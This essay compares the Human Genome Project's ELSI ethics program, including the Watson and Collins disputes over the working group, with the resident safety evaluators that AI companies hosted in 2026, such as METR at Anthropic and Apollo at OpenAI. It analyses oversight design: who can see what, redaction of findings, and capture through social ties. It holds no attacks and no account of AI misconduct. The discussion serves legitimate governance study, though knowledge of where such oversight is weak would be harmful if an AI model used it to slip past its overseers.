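# Embedded Ethics Programs in Science as a Precedent for Resident Safety Researchers at AI Companies

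## What it means to place critics inside a research program

An embedded critic works inside or beside a research program to examine its risks or its ethical and social effects. Large science projects have paid for such critics since 1989, when the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to map and sequence human DNA, set up a program on its own ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). AI companies adopted a version of the idea in 2026. In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The science projects provide nearly four decades of evidence on whether embedded critics change the work or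 mostly make their hosts look responsible.

### Forms of involvement

Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024), in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*, distinguish three ways in which science projects have brought in ethicists and social scientists. In the loosest, a scholar wins a grant to study a question of her own choosing alongside the science, and the scientists need never read what she publishes. In consultation, the scientists ask for advice when they think they need it, so the adviser mostly hears about problems they have already recognized as ethical ones. In the closest form, the ethicist joins the research team and has a place in the study's protocol. The National Human Genome Research Institute, the US government's main genomics funder, now often requires an "embedded ELSI team" in the large collaborative projects it funds.

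Some writers call a project "integrated" only if ethics has been part of the science from the start, and use "embedded" for ethics research that need not be connected to the science around it. Others use the two words interchangeably, so a program's label is a poor guide to what its critics do.

The precedent for resident supervision under law comes from banking rather than science. Bank supervisors work for a public authority, sit among the bank's own staff and hold powers that the bank did not give them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this precedent in September 2026 when he committed the company to hosting evaluators. The newsletter writer SE Gyges objected to the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. The same is true of the host in any voluntary arrangement. A resident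 evaluator, meaning an embedded critic whom an outside organization employs to assess the safety of an AI company's models or practices, works inside the company much as a bank examiner works inside a bank, but without the examiner's legal powers.

### Co-optation, marginalization and capture

The usual charge against embedded critics is co-optation, a term the sociologist Philip Selznick popularized in his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*. The book is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran development programs across a poor region of the American South. Selznick defined co-optation as the absorption of new people into an organization's leadership or policy-making structure "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". The concept was already in wide use outside sociology when Betz (1964) quoted that definition in *Philip Selznick*.

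Selznick argued that co-optation can give outsiders power over an organization as well as win their support for it, and later usage often leaves out the first effect. The authority gave much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their allies, and in return got local support that a new federal agency badly needed. But the colleges also gained enough influence to pull the agency's farm and land policies toward the better-off farmers they served. Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an organization shares actual power with people strong enough to demand it. In formal co-optation, the newcomers get seats, titles, and some of the responsibility for decisions, while power stays where it was.

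People who say that an ethics program was co-opted nearly always mean formal co-optation, in which the host absorbs its critics, draws legitimacy or useful labor from them, and doesn't change course. *Mapping key issues and useful theory*, a review of participatory health research, describes how public involvement in British services spread after a series of crises in the 1980s and looked like a response to public concern while limiting the public's actual influence. Scholars of social movements have a related definition, in which opponents take over the content of a movement's language "while subverting its intent". *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective*, a study of gender-equality work in Austrian universities, quotes that definition but warns that reading such work as co-opted has its own problems. One problem with applying the charge to embedded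 critics is that no evidence could disprove it if critics count as co-opted when they join the host and irrelevant when they refuse. The obvious test is whether the host changed course.

Marginalization is a different failure, in which the host keeps its critics but gives them no access, no resources, or no reader with a duty to answer them. Apollo Research tests AI models for covert misbehavior and was itself preparing to become a resident evaluator. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if evaluators see too little, have too few people, or produce findings that have little effect on decisions.

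Capture is an overseer's drift toward the interests or outlook of the body it oversees. It presupposes that the overseer has some power, since that body gains little from winning over an overseer who has none.

Suppose a seed company is breeding a rice that tolerates salt water, and it gives an office at its field station to an ecologist who worries that the trait will spread to wild rice in the estuary. The company puts her on the steering committee, names her in the permit application, and asks her to write a leaflet for farmers about buffer strips. She has been co-opted if the neighbors stop objecting because she is there, and the trial goes ahead on the planned date at the planned site. She has been marginalized if she instead writes a careful report on pollen drift without ever getting the field data, and nobody has to read it. Capture could happen if the state's agriculture department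 employed her instead, with power to halt the trial, and after four years of lunches with the breeders she came to think of drift as a nuisance to be managed and approved the trial.

The rice is planted in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The marginalized ecologist needs data and someone who must reply to her. The co-opted ecologist already attends every meeting, so more access would do little for her; she needs control over her own questions and the use of her name. The captured ecologist already has authority and access, but a colleague from another district who has never met the breeders might help her.

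### Levels of influence and design features

A critic inside a research program can have several kinds of influence, and she may have one without the others. She may affect which questions a project studies, how the staff do the work (for instance through a consent form, a containment rule or an extra test), or whether a piece of work goes ahead at all. She may also affect laws, professional guidelines or funders' conditions outside the project.

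The Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening Study, a $30 million American project that ran from 2000 to 2006, shows how much critics' influence can differ across these four levels. Hemochromatosis is an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron. It is simple to treat, and the study was meant to find out whether doctors should screen the general population for it. Karabin and colleagues, whose interviewees trace the embedded ELSI model to this study, report that its ELSI researchers dealt directly with the scientists and could in theory shape the work while it was under way. But the funder's 1998 call for proposals had already fixed the ELSI researchers' questions, their quantitative method and the periods in which they could collect data. They asked about the experience of screening, which left out the views of people who might have refused it. They had no effective way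 to challenge whether the study should proceed. Even so, their findings fed into clinical and public health guidelines. They had no influence at the first and third levels, possible influence at the second, and some at the fourth.

Much of that pattern follows from terms that somebody wrote down before the researchers arrived. Six such terms, or design features, recur in every arrangement of this kind, and each has a range:

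| Design feature | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The host, from a budget it can cut | A government, foundation or levy outside the host's control |
| Who appoints and dismisses | The host's managers | An outside employer or a public authority |
| Who sets the questions | The host or funder, in advance | The critic |
| What the critic can see | Publications and finished products | Whatever an employee sees, including drafts and failures |
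| What the critic can publish | Nothing without the host's consent | Everything, or everything but narrow redactions |
| Who must respond | Nobody | A named person, in writing, or an authority that can impose a remedy |

A generous term in one row does not make up for a restrictive one in another. The ELSI researchers in the hemochromatosis study worked close to the science but had little say over what to ask about it. Small differences within a row can also matter a good deal. On publication, for example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and did so. Readers therefore know that they can't fully check the conclusions, which is worse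 than seeing the evidence but much better than not knowing that any is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work.

### Why influence is hard to establish

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a critic, so it is hard to establish that the critic changed anything. In the hemochromatosis study, for example, Karabin and colleagues credit the embedded research with an impact on the guidelines, which advised against screening the general population. But the guidelines rested both on inconclusive evidence about the health benefits and risks and on lasting concerns about cost, insurability, the link between genes and race, and the psychological effect of telling people their results. The inconclusive medical evidence alone might have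 led to the same advice.

An expert workshop in 1997, before the study started, had already decided unanimously that population screening was premature. The Human Genome Project's ELSI program cosponsored it, so some of the credit may belong to ethicists at the workshop, but not to those inside the study. In the embedded surveys, by contrast, respondents widely accepted genetic screening and reported no discrimination, and the study's scientists took this as support for bringing genomics further into the clinic.

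Critics can get credit for changes that would have happened anyway, because the scientists already had the same worry or a new law was coming. It is just as easy to overlook influence the critics did have. A biologist who knows what the ethicist across the corridor will say may drop an experiment from her plans without any minutes or emails recording it, and a year later she may sincerely believe the idea never appealed to her. Interviews help only so far, because the host wants to show a return on its money, the critic may need the contract renewed, and some scientists would rather not admit that an outsider talked them out of something.

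Some better evidence exists. Drafts from before and after a critic's comment can show a change, and so can a host's reversal of an earlier refusal. A sister project with no critic gives some basis for comparison. Testimony against the witness's own interest, such as a critic's admission that she achieved little, deserves extra weight. But this evidence is fragmentary, and thirty-five years after the ELSI program began, Karabin and colleagues were still calling for someone to define and measure the outcomes that matter.

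The record probably also overstates conflict, because quarrels produce resignation letters, press coverage and official reviews, while a critic who persuades colleagues informally leaves nothing in writing. A lack of records is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that everybody heeded the critic or that everybody forgot about her.

### The dilemma of closeness

The case for placing critics inside a research program is that outsiders see too little of the work, and see it too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about AI. Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and some of the most severe risks may arise in that period. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For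 example, a tester who has only the finished model can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. Similarly, a biology laboratory's published paper reports the experiment the team ran but may leave out the alternatives it discussed in a meeting months earlier.

Critics placed inside a research program depend on their host in practical ways. A critic who needs the host's permission to enter the building, read the files or keep her salary has a reason to avoid a finding that would end the arrangement. Anthropic accepts part of this point, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator with no financial tie still relies on the company for access, which is the reason for working inside it.

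The other form is social. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR would probably have to step aside. The disclosed ties show a risk of capture, but not that capture has happened. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company and comes out less worried may have adopted the company's outlook, or may have learned that the worry was mistaken. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless she can publish enough of her evidence for them to judge.

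Legal authority like that of bank supervisors reduces practical dependence on the host much more than social dependence. The host cannot shut the examiner out, but she still spends her working life among its staff. Embedded ethicists in genomics have usually had neither legal authority nor distance from their hosts. Their projects ask them to help bring genomic medicine into the clinic and to anticipate the harm it might do there, and Karabin and colleagues describe them as having governance work to do but little power to do it.

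## The Human Genome Project's ethics working group, 1989 to 1997

The Human Genome Project's ethics program began with a promise James Watson made at a press conference in the autumn of 1988. Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, was taking charge of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In answer to a reporter's question, he said that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996) dates the promise to October 1 and gives the share as 3 to 5 percent. Karabin and colleagues describe two press conferences. At the first, in September, Watson promised "considerable emphasis" on ethics, and at the second, a few days later, he offered up to 3 percent. In both accounts, he had not cleared the idea with NIH, and the congressional subcommittee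 that funded the agency was as surprised as the biologists were.

Watson had reasons to offer something. In the 1970s he had taken part in the dispute over recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and wrote their own safety rules, while critics objected that a field should not regulate itself. According to Karabin and colleagues, Watson came away worried that irrational public fears would lead to rules that interfered with research. By 1988 two official planning studies for the genome project had raised the dangers of genetic discrimination and commercialization. The bioethicist Thomas Murray had also told a congressional hearing, with Watson in the room, that Congress, federal agencies and foundations should encourage research and public debate on these dangers.

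Karabin and colleagues conclude that Watson's promise was close to inevitable. Juengst, who ran the ethics branch of NIH's genome center from 1990 to 1994, agrees that the issues were familiar but points out that nobody had suggested the project itself should pay for work on them. Outside pressure explains why Watson needed an answer on ethics better than it explains why he offered a share of his own budget.

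Some of Watson's colleagues thought the offer foolish. At a briefing in 1990, a senior NIH official asked him why he wanted to subsidize "self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that, for better or worse, the ethical issues were already public. The official asked why he would magnify them and draw more attention to them.

The Department of Energy, which ran the other part of the American project, at first set aside no money for ethics. Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, raised this with one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that he told the official the department's decision would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". According to *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna, 1995), Watson warned the department that if it did not pay for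 ethics directly, Congress would "chop your head off". The department then committed 3 percent of its genome research money to ethics.

NIH's share also started at 3 percent, and it reached 5 percent in 1991. In June 1993 Congress wrote the figure into law through the NIH Revitalization Act, which required the genome center to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on "reviewing and funding proposals" about the project's ethical and legal issues. After that no director could cut the set-aside on his own. But the requirement covered grants to outside scholars. It did not protect funding for the program's working group of advisers, which Dolan and colleagues note came from the two agencies' administrative budgets.

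### The ELSI hypothesis

Watson and Juengst described the program as an experiment based on a hypothesis. Juengst's "ELSI hypothesis" is that if a government funds science together with research and public deliberation on the uses of the new knowledge, its science policies will be better informed and more robust. Dolan and colleagues give a stronger version of the hypothesis, that setting aside part of the project's own budget is the best way to produce informed policy for the project.

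Juengst's version of the claim would be true if the studies improved policy at all. Testing the version in Dolan and colleagues would require comparing the set-aside with an alternative, such as an independent national commission, but the United States had no such commission on genetics at the time. No one had settled what outcome to measure, either. Karabin and colleagues describe a program that worked out its goals as it went along, without agreement on who should set its agenda.

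### Nancy Wexler's working group

The working group began in January 1989, before NIH had a genome center. Its chair was Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist who studied Huntington's disease and led a foundation for research on hereditary disorders. The six other original members came from genetics, law and ethics, and several had served on national bioethics panels. At least one, the molecular biologist Jonathan Beckwith, was openly skeptical about the genome project, and a fellow member told Hanna that Watson had felt strongly about having him there.

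The members' legal position was weak. All except Wexler were temporary consultants whom the genome center's director could dismiss at will. Their meetings were open to the public, but nobody advertised them. When disability groups and families with genetic diseases asked for seats, the working group instead invited as many guests to each meeting as it had members.

At first the group's job was to decide what scholars should study. Its list of topics included insurance, employment, the history of eugenics and the nature of free will, and NIH and the Department of Energy used the list to invite grant applications. In 1990 David Obey, a congressman on the subcommittee that controlled NIH's budget, pressed Watson for practical results. Watson responded by presenting the research program as one that would also produce policy, and he urged the group to become "proactive". The group chose four priorities: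 the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, the privacy of genetic information, discrimination, and education.

The group could hold workshops, set up task forces, publish statements and help steer the grants. It could also develop what were officially called "policy options", which were recommendations to whoever had the power to make the rules, but no agency had to respond to them. Juengst adds that the group itself did little of the work, because it met too rarely for sustained deliberation. Individual members accomplished more as grantees or as leaders of task forces.

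The working group's most ambitious effort was its task force on genetic information and insurance, formed in January 1991. American health insurers could then set prices or refuse customers based on expected medical costs, so a test that predicted disease could leave a healthy person uninsurable. The task force brought together insurers, employers' benefit plans, patient and consumer groups, and scholars who held ELSI grants on the subject. In a report published in May 1993, its members argued that the distinction between genetic and other health information was becoming impossible to defend, since most diseases have both genetic and non-genetic causes. They therefore recommended that everyone have access to basic health care, and that no one's past, present or future health be used to deny coverage or set its price.

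The recommendations reached the White House task force on health reform, and Wexler briefed its chair, Hillary Clinton, at an awards dinner. The administration included them in its 1993 health bill, which failed in Congress. Some genome scientists thought that the group had lost touch with their work, and one complained that it should "let Hillary pay for it" if it wanted to reform health care.

A smaller intervention shows that judgments of the group can depend heavily on when they are made. In 1991 the group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, to protect people with disease genes under the new Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission refused, and Hanna recorded that the final regulations included none of the group's recommendations. After about three years of argument involving ELSI grantees, a Senate committee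 and the Justice Department, the commission changed its position in 1995 and agreed that the act covered genetic testing of job applicants. The reversal is fairly good evidence of the group's influence, although the group shares the credit with the others who argued for the change.

The group also affected how new tests entered medicine. After researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis, doctors could test whether healthy people carried it, but other NIH institutes would not fund trials of mass screening. With Watson's encouragement, the working group pressed the genome center to fund them, and the studies began in 1992. Besides whether the test worked, they examined what people understood and how the results affected them. Hanna thought the studies came too late to shape the debate on screening, but she credited them with setting a lasting precedent, since the National Cancer Institute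 soon took a similar approach to a test for cancer risk.

### The charge that it could not make policy

In October 1991 a House committee asked what would happen if an ELSI paper contained a good idea for a law. Bernadine Healy, the director of NIH, called the program "quite removed and quite independent". When pressed, she said a legislative proposal would go from an assistant secretary to the secretary of health, and then to the White House through its budget office. The program's scholars could publish what they liked, but the administration would decide which of their proposals to support.

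The Committee on Government Operations reported in April 1992 that the ELSI programs were well designed to support academic research but had no process for turning results into recommendations to Congress or the executive branch. It proposed a separate advisory commission. According to Juengst, the committee ignored the working group's efforts, except to comment that the group was too narrow to win support for its proposals.

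Hanna, a policy consultant writing for the Institute of Medicine, developed the criticism in an essay subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?". Her main complaint was that the program had no authority over policy and no clear way to get information to the people who did. The genome center had promised to secure the confidentiality of test results, set standards for clinicians and control the quality of tests. She called these "awesome goals for an entire government", let alone seven people. Grant competitions did not help much, because only academics could enter them and the results came out as journal articles. The insurance industry's own associations had studied genetic testing and issued recommendations before the task force reported.

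The group also missed the issue of gene patenting, which arose within NIH itself. The agency tried to patent gene fragments, and the dispute contributed to Watson's resignation in 1992. Hanna called patenting the genome project's first policy consequence, but it was not among the group's main priorities. One member told her that the group had assumed other staff at the genome center were handling commercial questions. The group lacked information about its host's plans, and more legal authority over insurers would not have provided it.

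Murray, the bioethicist who had testified in 1988, had joined the group by then and did not claim much power for it. He wrote that experts of this kind "lack the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done". Juengst was mystified by the complaint about missing "policy mechanisms". The program had used an expert panel to reach doctors, a report to reach the White House and a letter to reach the employment commission, and he thought this variety was more useful than a single official channel. His examples show that the group could make itself heard, but they don't rebut the House committee's point that officials were free to ignore it.

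### The conflict with Francis Collins

Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist, took over the genome center in 1993. He had helped search for a breast cancer gene and said he felt personally responsible for the discrimination that women might suffer once a test existed. By 1993 the ELSI program had run for four years and spent $20 million, according to a summary in the journal *Science*. Critics were asking what it had produced, and Collins wanted policy recommendations from it.

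His first steps strengthened the working group. At a meeting in December 1993, he argued that it should become a proper deliberative body. He paid for two professional staff positions from the budget for his own new laboratories, although others had proposed taking the money from ELSI grants. The group gained clinicians, genome scientists and members of the lay public. A mission statement of December 1994 gave it responsibility to "explore and propose" policy options. It also launched a second major task force, on genetic testing.

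The quarrel developed over the next two years. Much of what is known about it comes from Lori Andrews, a law professor who succeeded Wexler as chair in 1995 and published her account in 1999. Andrews said that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination or a vote. The group already included scientists, so her objection was to the procedure. Collins probably had the formal right to do this, because members served at the director's pleasure. Karabin and colleagues, who draw on Andrews and Beckwith among others, report that Collins and his staff also limited the group's budget and number of meetings.

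The sharpest disagreements concerned behavioral genetics, the study of how genes affect behavior and mental traits. *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that claimed that IQ scores differ by race, had raised fears that genomics would revive scientific racism. The working group wanted to publish a statement on the book's errors quickly and to fund work on the social implications of behavioral genetics. Collins and his staff delayed the statement, and early in 1996 Collins vetoed a planned anthology on the subject.

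The center argued that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioral genetics. This was a reasonable description of the laboratory work, which was mapping and sequencing DNA, but using it to limit the ethics program was hard to reconcile with the project's own plan. The topics that NIH and the Department of Energy had published for ELSI research in 1990 included the misuse of behavioral genetics to support eugenics or prejudice.

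Andrews resigned in February 1996, citing interference with the group's budget and its position statements. Collins denied that he had prevented the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a director can delay a statement and refuse to pay for a book while leaving each member free to speak. Andrews was defending the group's ability to speak collectively.

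Troy Duster, a sociologist who became acting chair, wanted the group to be independent of the genome center. Tests were arriving much faster than treatments, a gap he called "a time-bomb", and he thought it "particularly absurd" to give 95 percent of the money to mapping and sequencing and 5 percent to the social consequences. "What about 50:50?" he asked. Juengst noted that the whole ELSI program had paid out a little over $10 million by 1993, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year.

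Equal funding would have paid for much more scholarship, but it would not by itself have settled the dispute with Collins. The law already set a minimum for the grants when he vetoed the anthology. The working group needed a budget and a right to publish that the director did not control, and Duster's call for autonomy addressed that need more directly than his call for money.

### The evaluation and the end of the group

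On April 30, 1996, Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the working group. The committee's co-chairs were Mark Rothstein, a health lawyer, and Anne Spence, a geneticist who sat on the genome center's advisory council. They chose the other members, including a religious ethicist, a genome scientist and Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist who had studied the genome project. Genome center staff collected documents, but the members did all the interviewing and drafting.

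In its December report, the Joint NIH/DOE Committee concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body and that the group sat in the wrong part of government. The task force on genetic testing, for example, was technically a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council within one NIH center. The center's narrow mission of mapping and sequencing made it a poor place to make policy on medical records or health insurance.

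The committee also reported that people had raised "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, and about staff not sharing essential information with it. It described strong differences of opinion about the withheld information and declined to resolve them. Karabin and colleagues say that this corroborated Andrews's complaint about autonomy, but it did so only in part.

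It recommended that a small research evaluation committee replace the working group and oversee the ELSI grants, that NIH coordinate the ethics work of its institutes, and that policy move to a new advisory committee in the office of the secretary of health and human services. It thought this last arrangement offered "the greatest independence that can be achieved within government". The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of the change. The genome center's council endorsed all three recommendations in February 1997, and in July the two agencies set up a planning and evaluation group for the grants.

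### Removal or transfer

Dolan and colleagues offer two interpretations without choosing between them. In one, Collins and Patrinos ordered the evaluation to get rid of a body that could act like an independent commission and set an agenda at odds with NIH's priorities. The groups that replaced it inside the genome center reviewed grants and suggested research topics. An interviewee told Karabin and colleagues that the center's leaders wanted control of the legislative agenda and "managed to kill the working group".

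The other interpretation is that the group's policy work moved to better-placed bodies. The United States had a National Bioethics Advisory Commission from 1996, Collins created a bioethics committee for all of NIH in July 1997, and the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing in June 1998. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed the ELSI program from the 1990s, give this account in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. They describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning and the working group as badly placed to affect national policy.

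Elke Jordan, the center's deputy director, said at the May 1996 meeting of the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research that the evaluation had been under discussion before Andrews resigned, according to the council's *Summary of Meeting*. Jordan was hardly neutral, but she said it in front of Duster, who sat on the council, and reporters from *Science* who also attended. If she was right, the evaluation did not begin as retaliation for the resignation, but it could still have begun as a response to the quarrel, which predated the resignation.

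The recommendation to move policy elsewhere had precedents. The House committee had called for a separate commission in 1992, before Collins arrived, and Hanna had argued that the working group was too small and unrepresentative to make policy. People who wanted ethics advisers to have more power had therefore proposed much the same change as people who may have wanted to sideline them.

But the transfer was incomplete. About a year and a half passed between the evaluation and the chartering of the new committee, which at first covered genetic testing rather than genetics policy as a whole. Dolan and colleagues doubt that many of the successor bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities. The genome center also lost a group that had worked beside the scientists and claimed a right to comment on policy, a role that a higher-level body could not fill, whatever Collins intended.

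### Public relations and co-optation

Critics had suspected the program's motives from the start. Bioethicists worried that it would shield the genome project from outside criticism or buy the silence of scholars who might otherwise object. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, announced that it would not apply for its funding, to protect the group's independence.

Andrews reported that Watson told a meeting on genetics policy that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", and that he had wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star and diplomat, to lead it. This remark is the most damaging evidence about his motives, but it comes from one witness, who had left the group after a bitter dispute, and Watson may have been joking. It also fits badly with several things he did. He wanted a skeptic on the group, pushed it to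 take on cystic fibrosis screening when other institutes would not, pressed the Department of Energy to pay its share, and suggested that ethics spending might rise to 10 percent. But he may have hoped for a quiet committee in 1988 and changed his mind later.

The charge of co-optation depends less on his motives than on whether the project changed course. The decision to go ahead was never reconsidered, and the program was not designed to raise the question. Juengst concedes that the program took the value of genome research for granted, and that this ruled out ELSI-funded discussion of whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. An early workshop that drew up research priorities for the program gave no priority rating to the question of whether the project should proceed.

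The program did change how the project sequenced the genome. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first human reference sequence would come from one anonymous person. The scientists saw no great problem, but people in the ELSI community pointed out that someone might identify the donor, exposing both the donor and the donor's relatives to discrimination. Boyer and McEwen report that the agencies then recruited more donors under a new consent procedure and in 1996 issued their first guidance on human subjects in large-scale sequencing. Boyer and McEwen acknowledge that this arguably slowed the research. They both worked for the program and had an interest in its reputation, but the guidance is a public document, and agencies that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to accept a delay.

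Formal co-optation, meaning seats without power, describes the working group's legal position better than its behavior. The group produced statements that Collins could veto, so it was not purely decorative. By 1996 its members were complaining about missing information, a limited budget and a director who could hold up their statements. Those complaints are closer to a description of marginalization.

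Juengst defended the program by pointing to its grants. He called it an "un-commission", meaning a lasting network of independent scholars who would follow genetics and bring their findings to the doctors, agencies or legislators who could use them. He wrote that national commissions "come and go" and are captive to politics while they last. Congress's biomedical ethics board had collapsed over abortion before its advisory committee issued a report. ELSI grantees, by contrast, chose their own questions and won their funding through peer review. One geneticist told Juengst that ELSI was the only federal science program he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Some grantees used their funding to criticize the genome project's priorities, its metaphors and its assumptions about the power of genes.

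Juengst's best example began at a 1991 conference, where patients and scientists asked how researchers should treat the relatives of people in genetic studies. The subject was on none of the program's priority lists. Within about two years, the discussion had led to a new chapter in the federal guidebook for research ethics boards. Juengst also credits grantees with helping to slow the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to collect DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous populations. An ELSI-funded historian predicted a hostile political reaction, and both NIH and the Department of Energy declined to support the plan. This is weaker evidence, because the reaction itself might have deterred the agencies.

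Other evidence weakens Juengst's claim that the grants were independent. He himself reported that after Collins's changes, staff had to defend studies of the history and assumptions of genomics at ever greater length to get them funded, even when peer reviewers had approved them. Andrews later claimed that all but one of the projects in one funding round concerned the two genes that Collins's own laboratory studied. If she was right, the center had considerable influence over which questions scholars studied, even though they were free to reach their own conclusions.

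Peer review gave grantees some protection that the working group lacked. In the early 1990s NIH canceled an approved ELSI grant for a conference on crime, then restored it after a national controversy. No comparable procedure protected the working group's anthology. In an essay already in proof in January 1996, a few weeks before Andrews resigned, Juengst warned that the group was making a mistake by becoming something like a commission. It had taken on a commission's responsibilities, but the director could still dismiss its members at will.

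## Genome ethics after 1997: research grants and ethicists inside clinical studies

In 1997 the genome center became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Its ethics program kept its legally protected grants budget but no longer had a role in policy. Three successive groups of advisers have followed the old working group. According to Dolan and colleagues, these groups analyze the grants and suggest priorities to the institute's council. In a 2003 paper, the second group wrote that NHGRI's job was to fund research and that the institute had no authority to supervise policymaking. The group proposed that grantees build a body of knowledge and that the institute's office of policy, communications and education take the findings to policymakers.

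Two years later the same advisers listed the weak translation of research into policy among the program's "persistent challenges". They repeated the House committee's 1992 judgment that a grants program inside the government was "statutorily not capable" of presenting policy recommendations to the country, yet implied that grantees should do some of this work because grantees knew the findings best. Dolan and colleagues would either stop expecting academics to produce material for policymakers or train and support a few of them to do it properly. They think agencies outside NIH should make the policy itself.

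The reorganization may have had one benefit for the researchers. Karabin and colleagues argue that the program gained some control over its agenda, since it no longer had to follow any one genome scientist's research interests. It still had to fit NHGRI's strategic plans, and the 2003 plan focused on the "therapeutic promise of genomics" and on moving genetics into the clinic.

### The grants budget

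The program received $1.57 million in 1990, $18.9 million in 2016 and about $22 million in 2020. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports $23.53 million for 2023, or 5 percent of the institute's spending on outside research. About 60 percent of the 2023 money went to projects that scholars had proposed, and another 11 percent to training they had applied for. Research centers and other activities that NHGRI had initiated received 22 percent. Only $0.7 million, or 3 percent, paid for ethics research embedded in larger genomics projects. The Department of Energy eventually closed its smaller program.

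Scholars could choose their questions, but the type of grant probably influenced what they chose. When the first group of advisers reviewed the portfolio in 2000, they found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses, and suspected that NIH's standard research grant was partly responsible. They also reported that some scientists remained "indifferent or even hostile" to the work.

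Much of the field still depends on a single funder. *ELSIcon2024* (Dolan, Cho and Lee, 2025) introduced a journal issue that grew out of the field's main conference. NHGRI paid for the issue, sponsored the conference and supported all three authors' salaries. The same three scholars suggested in 2022 that NHGRI's portfolio might have gaps in work critical of genome science, and two of them later joined Karabin in a harsher critique, supported by a National Science Foundation grant. NHGRI's funding clearly hasn't stopped them from publishing criticism. Its effect is harder to know for scholars who never applied, or who toned down a proposal to get it funded.

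The set-aside protects grant money but not the staff who run the program or publicize its results. In March 2025 NIH declined to renew the contract of NHGRI's longtime director, Eric Green. About two weeks later his successor, the lawyer Vence Bonham, told staff that he had unexpectedly been put on administrative leave, according to Fierce Biotech's *After Eric Green's exit* (2025). On April 2 the health department's layoffs eliminated the institute's communications office.

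Zachary Utz, the institute's archivist, described the layoffs in Contingent Magazine's *The Losses* (2025). The layoffs targeted communications, policy and education offices across NIH. The advisers had wanted NHGRI's own staff to do this kind of work with ELSI findings. The history program closed too, and its archive of about half a million pages on the Human Genome Project became inaccessible. A year earlier, the program had helped a journalist investigate how the project had misled DNA donors in Buffalo, New York.

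In September 2025 the ELSI program could not update its web pages, and its staff did not know whether NHGRI would keep a website. The institute's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) records that the program's current advisers suggested reaching researchers through professional societies' mailing lists. The advisers also thought it "imperative" for the institute to tell researchers that it valued their work and still had money to fund it.

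The grants have continued. On the day in May 2026 when the council received that report, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed keeping the open calls for ELSI projects with only minor changes. In *Director's Update*, the institute's acting director, Hutter (2026), gave the institute's total budget for 2026 as $663.2 million and the president's request for 2027 as $620 million. The set-aside is a percentage, so if Congress agreed to that cut and spread it evenly, the minimum for ELSI would fall by about 6.5 percent.

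Hutter (2026) explained in *Inside Extramural* that the institute also now commits the full cost of more grants at the start, partly because it has fewer staff to manage them. That gives the researchers who win grants more security but leaves less of each year's budget for new grants.

### Laws and rulings credited to ELSI research

Grantees could not make policy, so much of the case for the program depends on whether others used their work to make it. Dolan and colleagues call ELSI research an "upstream contributor" to important laws and court decisions, and NHGRI makes similar claims in its publicity. Both have an interest in the answer, and the strength of the evidence varies from case to case.

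The oldest claim concerns the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which barred most health insurers from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition in someone who was not ill. Dolan and colleagues trace this provision to the working group's insurance task force, whose recommendations had gone into the Clinton health bill of 1993. That bill failed, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show that Congress drew on the task force when it wrote the later law. The provision also separates genetic predictions from other health information, a distinction the task force had argued was becoming impossible to defend. The task force's main proposal, basic health care for everyone, did not become law.

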